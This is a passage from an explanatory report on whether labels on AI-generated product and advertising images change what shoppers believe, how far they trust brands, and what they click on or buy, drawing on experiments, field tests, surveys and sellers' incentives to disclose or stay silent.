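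### What does a missing label show?

Labelling some pictures can make viewers more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. Psychologists had already found this "implied truth effect" with fact-checking, where warnings on some false stories make people trust the others more because they assume those have been checked. Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels by labelling only three of the six AI-made pictures each participant saw. Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by roughly 0.05 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as belief in the labelled ones fell.

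This effect is very small for any one picture, but a shopper sees many more unlabelled pictures than labelled ones. Suppose 40 of the 100 pictures in an online shop are synthetic and the shop labels 20 of those. The 80 unlabelled pictures are then 60 photographs and 20 synthetic images. A shopper who assumes that every unlabelled picture is a photograph will be wrong about one in four of them.

Before looking for a label, the viewer should have put the chance that a picture was synthetic at 40%. Finding none should lower that to 25%, but she would be wrong to treat the missing label as proof that the picture isn't synthetic.

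How much the absence shows depends on how reliably the shop or platform labels its pictures. With the same 40 synthetic pictures in every hundred:

| Share of synthetic pictures with a label | Pictures without a label | Synthetic pictures among them |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | About 94 | 36% |
| 50% | 80 | 25% |
| 90% | 64 | 6% |

The first row uses the labelling rate that Indicator found on Instagram in March 2026. At that rate, a missing label gives almost no information about whether a picture is AI-generated. LeeYouk cites another audit, in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that contained standard machine-readable marks.

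Viewers may expect far more labelling than they get. Most people in discussions held by Höltervennhoff and colleagues thought platforms should label every AI-generated picture, partly because they foresaw problems if only some were labelled. The EU's rules don't require this, so a shopper who expects full labelling could mistake the generated room behind a real sofa for a photograph.

### How far do these results apply to shopping?

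The evidence on recognising faces and on what people take "AI-generated" to mean should apply fairly well to synthetic models. The results on accuracy are harder to apply to advertising, because news readers and shoppers use pictures differently. A news picture is supposed to record an event, so learning that AI made it removes a reason to believe the event happened. A shopper wants to know whether the picture matches the dress, which exists whether or not anyone photographed it.

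If shoppers use labels as a shortcut anyway, the test pictures would have these results:

- **Picture A**, with a label, resembles a true claim with an AI-generated picture. Shoppers would doubt a dress that is exactly as shown.
- **Picture B**, with a label, is where the label should work best. It corrects the belief that the model posed in the dress, though it may also create unjustified doubt about the dress.
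- **Pictures C and D**, with a label, resemble false claims with AI-generated pictures. Shoppers would be right to be more careful, but wouldn't know which detail to doubt.
- **Pictures C and D**, without a label, would gain a little credibility from the labels on other pictures. So would a misleading photograph.

Labels could have less effect in a shop than in the experiments. People expect advertisements to flatter the product, so a label may add little to the doubt they already have. Labels would also not help shoppers tell pictures apart if a shop used AI for all of them, as About You plans to do. But a shopper about to spend money may study a picture for much longer than a post in a feed, so she has more time to notice a label and think about it.

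No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI label changes what shoppers believe about a garment's fit, fabric or quality. Advertising studies more often measure trust in the company or willingness to buy, and either can fall even if beliefs about the garment stay the same.

The nearest evidence comes from *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025), which describes an online shopping system that shows AI-generated designs before the clothes are made. Six fashion designers and two retail specialists rated pictures without knowing which were AI-generated. They gave the AI-generated models realism scores about 90% as high as those of the real models, and rated the AI-generated pictures close to the others for material quality and colour. This suggests that even professionals see little in such pictures to make them doubt the fabric. But the pictures had no labels, and the experts judged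 how good the clothes looked, not whether a finished garment would match the picture.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take several real dresses and make one accurate and one flattering AI-generated picture of each. Shoppers would see the pictures with no label, with the label "AI-generated", or with a notice stating which parts AI had made. They would estimate how loose the waist is and how thick the fabric is, and choose a size to order. The researchers would compare these answers with the actual dress. A useful label would make the answers more accurate for the flattering pictures without making them less accurate for the accurate ones.

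## Do labels change trust and buying?

Shoppers can believe a labelled picture and still leave the page because they dislike how the shop made it. Many experiments find that people trust a person or company less after learning that it used AI. In one field test, labelled advertisements received almost a third fewer clicks than unlabelled human-made ones. Several other tests found no loss. The results differ partly because researchers measured different things. None of them counted how many clothes shoppers bought or returned.

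### Trust in people who disclose AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every one, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with the grading.

Two of the tasks resemble advertising. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a similar disclosure. But both situations differ considerably from buying clothes, because an investor depends on the firm's judgment for years and a client pays for the designer's own skill. Shoppers can think less of a brand's advertising and still want its clothes, which they can usually return.

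Schilke and Reimann think disclosure makes work look less legitimate because people still expect human effort in writing, thinking and design. Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by explaining that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result. According to EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a shop could lose trust even when the law requires it to disclose.

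People with a positive view of technology reacted less strongly, but frequent AI users reacted much like everyone else. Familiarity alone evidently doesn't remove the penalty, though the penalty may still fade as AI becomes a normal part of work.

### Does it help to explain how or why?

The most relevant fashion research comes from Southern Methodist University in Texas. In three studies, more than 700 American women saw advertisements in which a fictional brand promoted body positivity with AI-generated plus-size models. When the advertisements disclosed that the models were AI-generated, the women liked the brand less and were less willing to buy from it or recommend it.

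According to SMU, the loss disappeared when brands added a sentence explaining that the AI system had learned only from licensed photographs of real people with diverse body types. These brands did as well as brands that used no AI. Concrete facts about the collection, such as a size range from XXS to 6XL, also helped.

The sentence probably worked because it answered the complaint that the brand was using invented bodies to celebrate real ones. An ordinary raincoat advertisement doesn't invite that complaint, so the sentence might help less there. Many retailers also couldn't truthfully make the same claim, since some fashion tools were trained on scraped social media posts.

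An advertiser can also explain why it used AI. *The Impact of Generative AI Images on Consumer Attitudes in Advertising* (2025) tested this in China with 209 people, nearly all of them women, and mainly with advertisements for cosmetic medical treatments. About 52 people saw each of four versions. One version had real pictures, and the others had AI-generated ones with a stated reason for using AI:

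- **Privacy protection.** Ratings were about the same as for real pictures.
- **Visual appeal.** Ratings were slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance.
- **Cost efficiency.** Participants trusted the advertisement less than the one with real pictures and were less inclined to buy.

This is awkward for clothing retailers, who use AI mainly to save money. Privacy is a believable reason not to show a patient's face, but much less so for a catalogue model, whose job is to appear in photographs. A retailer that cited privacy anyway would be adding a doubtful claim to an honest label.

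An earlier experiment in the same paper had only 79 participants. Some saw photographs with a banner crediting a photographer, and others saw AI-generated pictures with a banner disclosing AI. Willingness to buy averaged 4.93 out of 7 for the photographs and 4.02 for the AI-generated ones. The two groups saw different pictures, so the banners may not explain the whole gap, although the researchers had chosen AI-generated pictures rated close to the photographs. When 130 other people rated pictures with no banner, the researchers found no significant difference between photographs and AI-generated pictures.

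### Experiments that found no effect

Two student projects tested fashion images directly and found no general penalty. *AI-Generated Models and Their Impact on Consumer Trust and Perceived Risk* (Melamed, 2026), an honours dissertation from Auckland, compared human models, AI-generated models and AI-generated models with a disclosure. The 202 participants reported similar levels of trust and perceived risk in all three conditions. Their ratings of how human the models seemed did differ, and participants who found a model less human tended to trust the shop less.

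In the master's thesis *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Kowarschik (2025) showed an AI-generated advertisement for Mango to women who knew the brand. Disclosing the use of AI did not significantly change how much they liked the advertisement or how authentic they found Mango. Most were indifferent to the disclosure, though a minority worried about authenticity, creativity or ethics.

Small studies like these can easily miss a real effect. If Melamed's three groups were equal in size, each had about 67 people, and a comparison of two groups would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time.

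In one experiment in *More Than Saying “It's AI”* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026), 269 people saw an advertisement for a fictitious backpack after reading either nothing about AI, a vague statement that AI had helped, or a detailed account of what it had done. The statements had no detectable effect on how much people liked the advertisement, with average ratings of 4.33, 4.34 and 4.44 out of 7 respectively.

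Participants who thought the statement explained AI's role clearly also found the production process more credible and liked the advertisement more. This is limited support for detailed labels, because participants in a generous mood may have rated both the explanation and the advertisement highly.

### What happens to clicks

Participants in these experiments reported what they thought or would do, while field tests record what people do when they don't know anyone is studying them.

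Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and two colleagues tested banner advertisements on websites and in apps through Google's display network. The main measure was the click-through rate, the share of displays that lead to a click. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that advertisements made entirely with AI had a rate up to 19% higher than those made by human experts. Disclosing the use of AI cut the rate by 31.5%.

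That drop is relative to unlabelled human-made advertisements, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. For every 100 clicks on a human-made advertisement, an unlabelled AI-made one would get up to 119 and a labelled one about 69.

Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* reports that the field test covered 105,999 displays. The examples in The Decoder's account advertise shampoo. A test of that size can give useful evidence about one campaign, but its exact result may not apply to other products, such as shirts or sofas.

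A separate set of eight studies, which used data from Meta as well as experiments, also found a drop in clicks, which MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure* gives as 2.23 percentage points. People took the disclosure as a sign that the advertiser had made little effort, and assumed that the product was poor too. The 2.23 figure isn't directly comparable with 31.5% because it is in percentage points. If 5% of people would have clicked without the disclosure, a drop of 2.23 points would remove about 45% of the clicks.

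The largest field dataset contains no labels, but it helps explain why labels might reduce clicks. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied advertisements that the company Taboola placed on news websites in the summer of 2023. It compared AI-generated and human-made pictures that the same advertiser launched on the same day for the same product, using 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers.

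On average, AI-generated and human-made pictures did equally well. The AI-generated ones did better only if they didn't look AI-generated. Viewers thought more than 45% of the AI-generated pictures were human-made, taking strong colours as a sign of AI and large faces as a sign of human work. If an AI-generated picture does better because viewers think it is a photograph, labelling it as AI-generated removes that advantage.

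Clicks also measure only part of an advertisement's purpose. Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (2026) tested 20 advertisements, half of them AI-generated, on 3,000 American consumers. Most people couldn't tell which were which, but the AI-generated ones produced less emotional engagement. Using AI could therefore bring an advertiser more clicks in the short term while weakening its brand.

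### Tests that found labels harmless

MediaScience, an American research company, tested four labels on a video advertisement with 900 people. Three were text labels shown at different times, and one was an icon that stayed on screen throughout. TV Technology's *Study* reports that none made a significant difference to liking, attitude to the brand or choice of brand. MediaScience also developed an AI video platform, so it has an interest in reassuring advertisers about labels.

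The figures for the icon are less reassuring than that summary. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports that 44% of the people who saw it had a positive attitude to the brand, compared with 51% of those who saw no label. With roughly 180 people in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance, but the icon could also have hurt attitudes to the brand. Text labels did better. About 70% of people who saw one enjoyed the advertisement, compared with 63% of those who saw no label.

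System1, which measures emotional responses to advertising, ran a similar test with the trade magazine The Drum and more than 1,500 consumers. Rewarx, which sells AI-generated product photography, reports in *AI Disclosure Labels Don't Hurt Ad Performance* that labelled AI advertisements scored 1.20 stars and unlabelled ones 1.18. The article is inconsistent, though, and also gives the unlabelled score as 1.04. Either figure supports the claim that labels do no harm, but the lower one would also suggest that they help.

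All three scores are low. Traditional advertisements average 2.3 stars on System1's scale, and 18 AI-assisted videos in a different System1 test averaged 3.4, according to Marketing Edge. The advertisements in The Drum's test evidently had little appeal for viewers with or without a label, so a label could not reduce that appeal much. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how labels affect pictures that shoppers love before they learn how the shop made them.

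### Why the results differ

A small change in attitude can cause a large change in clicks. On Taboola, only 0.71% of displays led to a click. If interest in an advertisement follows a bell curve and only the most interested 0.71% of people click, a label that lowered everyone's interest by 0.14 standard deviations would reduce the share who click to about 0.48%, a loss of roughly a third. An experiment comparing two groups of 90 or even 180 people would usually miss a change in attitude that small. The field test and the experiments that found no effect could therefore both be right.

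The kind of product probably matters too. In a study by Grigsby and others that Le and colleagues summarise, disclosing the use of AI did more harm when an advertisement focused on something intangible, such as the person providing a service, and less when the advertiser used AI only for tangible features. Buyers can inspect a raincoat when it arrives, unlike the care or craftsmanship that a brand advertises.

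AI-generated images are especially risky for luxury brands because these brands charge extra for craftsmanship. In experiments by To and others, which Le and colleagues also summarize, AI-generated advertisements made luxury brands seem less authentic and people less willing to buy, though highly creative pictures reduced the damage. Valentino faced a backlash in December 2025 after it posted an AI-made picture of a handbag, even though it disclosed that it had used AI. Rebecca Swift of Getty Images told the BBC, according to FashionUnited, that people hold expensive brands to a higher standard. Getty has a commercial interest, but her explanation fits To's results.

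A label can affect clicks only if people see it before they click. In the Chinese experiments, participants had to look at each picture, with its banner, for at least 30 seconds. A label behind a platform's menu probably reduces clicks very little, because few shoppers will see it in time.

Finally, viewers learn less from a label if the picture already looks artificial. The Taboola pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2, which is now very old. Newer generators produce more convincing pictures, so labelling could now hurt more sellers.

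### Shoppers ask for labels

In surveys, most people want disclosure. About 67% of respondents to a YouGov survey thought brands should disclose AI-generated product images, according to Le and colleagues, and the figure in Getty's research was close to 90%. In a 2026 survey of 502 Americans by Caimera, which sells AI imagery to fashion brands, 75% wanted disclosure. Asked about two brands that both use AI, 79% said they would trust the one that labels it.

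Such answers don't predict purchases, as the question about two brands shows. Respondents knew that both brands used AI, so they were choosing between an honest company and a secretive one. A shopper on a real website sees a picture labelled "AI-generated" and an unlabelled one, which she may take for a photograph. Caimera's own survey found that 85% of people couldn't reliably tell AI-generated pictures from real ones.

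People can want a label and also buy less because of it. Some people want ingredients listed on food packets so that they can avoid certain ingredients, and some shoppers may want AI labels so that they can avoid products advertised with AI images. Others simply think that disclosure is right. They can say so in a survey without giving anything up, but in a shop they have to weigh the label against the price, the colour and whether the dress is available in their size.

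People can also understate how much AI bothers them. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers* reports that people who had noticed AI-generated advertisements didn't say they disliked them more. Someone may answer sincerely and still skip a labelled advertisement without thinking about it.

In the MediaScience study, 60% of shoppers saw a strong need for labels when AI generates people, but only 45% did for product placement. These priorities are almost the reverse of what would protect them financially, because they can lose money when a picture shows the product inaccurately.

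### The incentive to say nothing

If labels reduce sales and few people notice when they are missing, a seller earns more by leaving them off. Suppose that an AI-generated picture earns a shop 10,000 euros in profit and that a label would cut this by 20%, or 2,000 euros. Being exposed for hiding its use of AI would cost the shop 8,000 euros in lost customers, refunds and fines.

| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Cost of labelling | Cheaper choice |
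|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 euros | 2,000 euros | Silence |
| 25% | 2,000 euros | 2,000 euros | Neither |
| 50% | 4,000 euros | 2,000 euros | Labelling |

Advertisers generally lose less by leaving an AI-generated picture unlabelled when the cost of exposure, multiplied by the chance of it, is lower than the cost of labelling. Convincing pictures and unreliable platform detection both make exposure less likely. For a single picture, New York's $1,000 penalty for a first violation adds little to the cost of exposure.

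Competition makes voluntary labelling harder to sustain. A shop that labels its AI-generated images loses some customers to a rival that uses the same generator but doesn't label. If the first shop then drops its labels, the remaining labelled images stand out more, and the next shop that labels may lose more customers as a result. Sellers could all prefer a market where everyone labels and still each have a reason not to go first.

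People become slightly more trusting of unlabelled pictures when they see labels on others, so at present an advertiser is more likely to gain than lose by leaving an AI image unlabelled. If shoppers were instead suspicious of unlabelled pictures, shops that pay photographers would have a reason to advertise that their photographs are real, and AI users would gain little by not disclosing.

Sellers whose pictures mislead may have the strongest incentive to leave off the label. A shop using test picture C, which makes the garment look better than it does in real life, has already accepted some risk of complaints and may be less willing to add a label that makes shoppers look more closely.

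### Does being found out cost more?

The usual argument against hiding AI use is that exposure does more damage than disclosure. The best evidence for this comes from Schilke and Reimann, who found that trust fell furthest when a third party revealed that somebody had used AI, for example after running the work through a detector. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they conclude that being upfront may ultimately be the better policy.

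The meal-kit company HelloFresh withdrew an AI-generated advertisement after a backlash over its failure to disclose AI, according to Le and colleagues. But Valentino and Guess disclosed their use of AI and also met backlashes, so disclosure doesn't always prevent one. News stories are a poor guide to how likely a backlash is, because they leave out undisclosed AI images that nobody noticed.

In the experiments, exposure was certain. A real seller has to weigh the damage from exposure by how likely it is, and a large but unlikely loss can still cost less on average than a small loss on every sale. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for famous brands, which have a reputation to lose and are watched closely by journalists and competitors. It is much weaker for a small shop that can close its account and reopen under another name.

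Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a mandatory policy if it is strictly enforced with tools such as AI detectors. But detectors make mistakes, and an honest shop could lose customers over a false accusation. Checking production records would be slower but fairer, since an authority could ask the shop for the original photograph.

A legal duty to label can also change what shoppers infer about the seller from the label. In another experiment by Le and colleagues, with 238 people, a clear explanation of AI's role encouraged clicks more when the advertisement also indicated that the disclosure complied with regulations. Stating that the law requires the label might therefore mean that it puts off slightly fewer shoppers. If every competitor that uses AI has to carry the same label, a shop that discloses its AI use also stops losing customers to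 rivals that don't disclose theirs, though it may still lose some to shops that use photographs.
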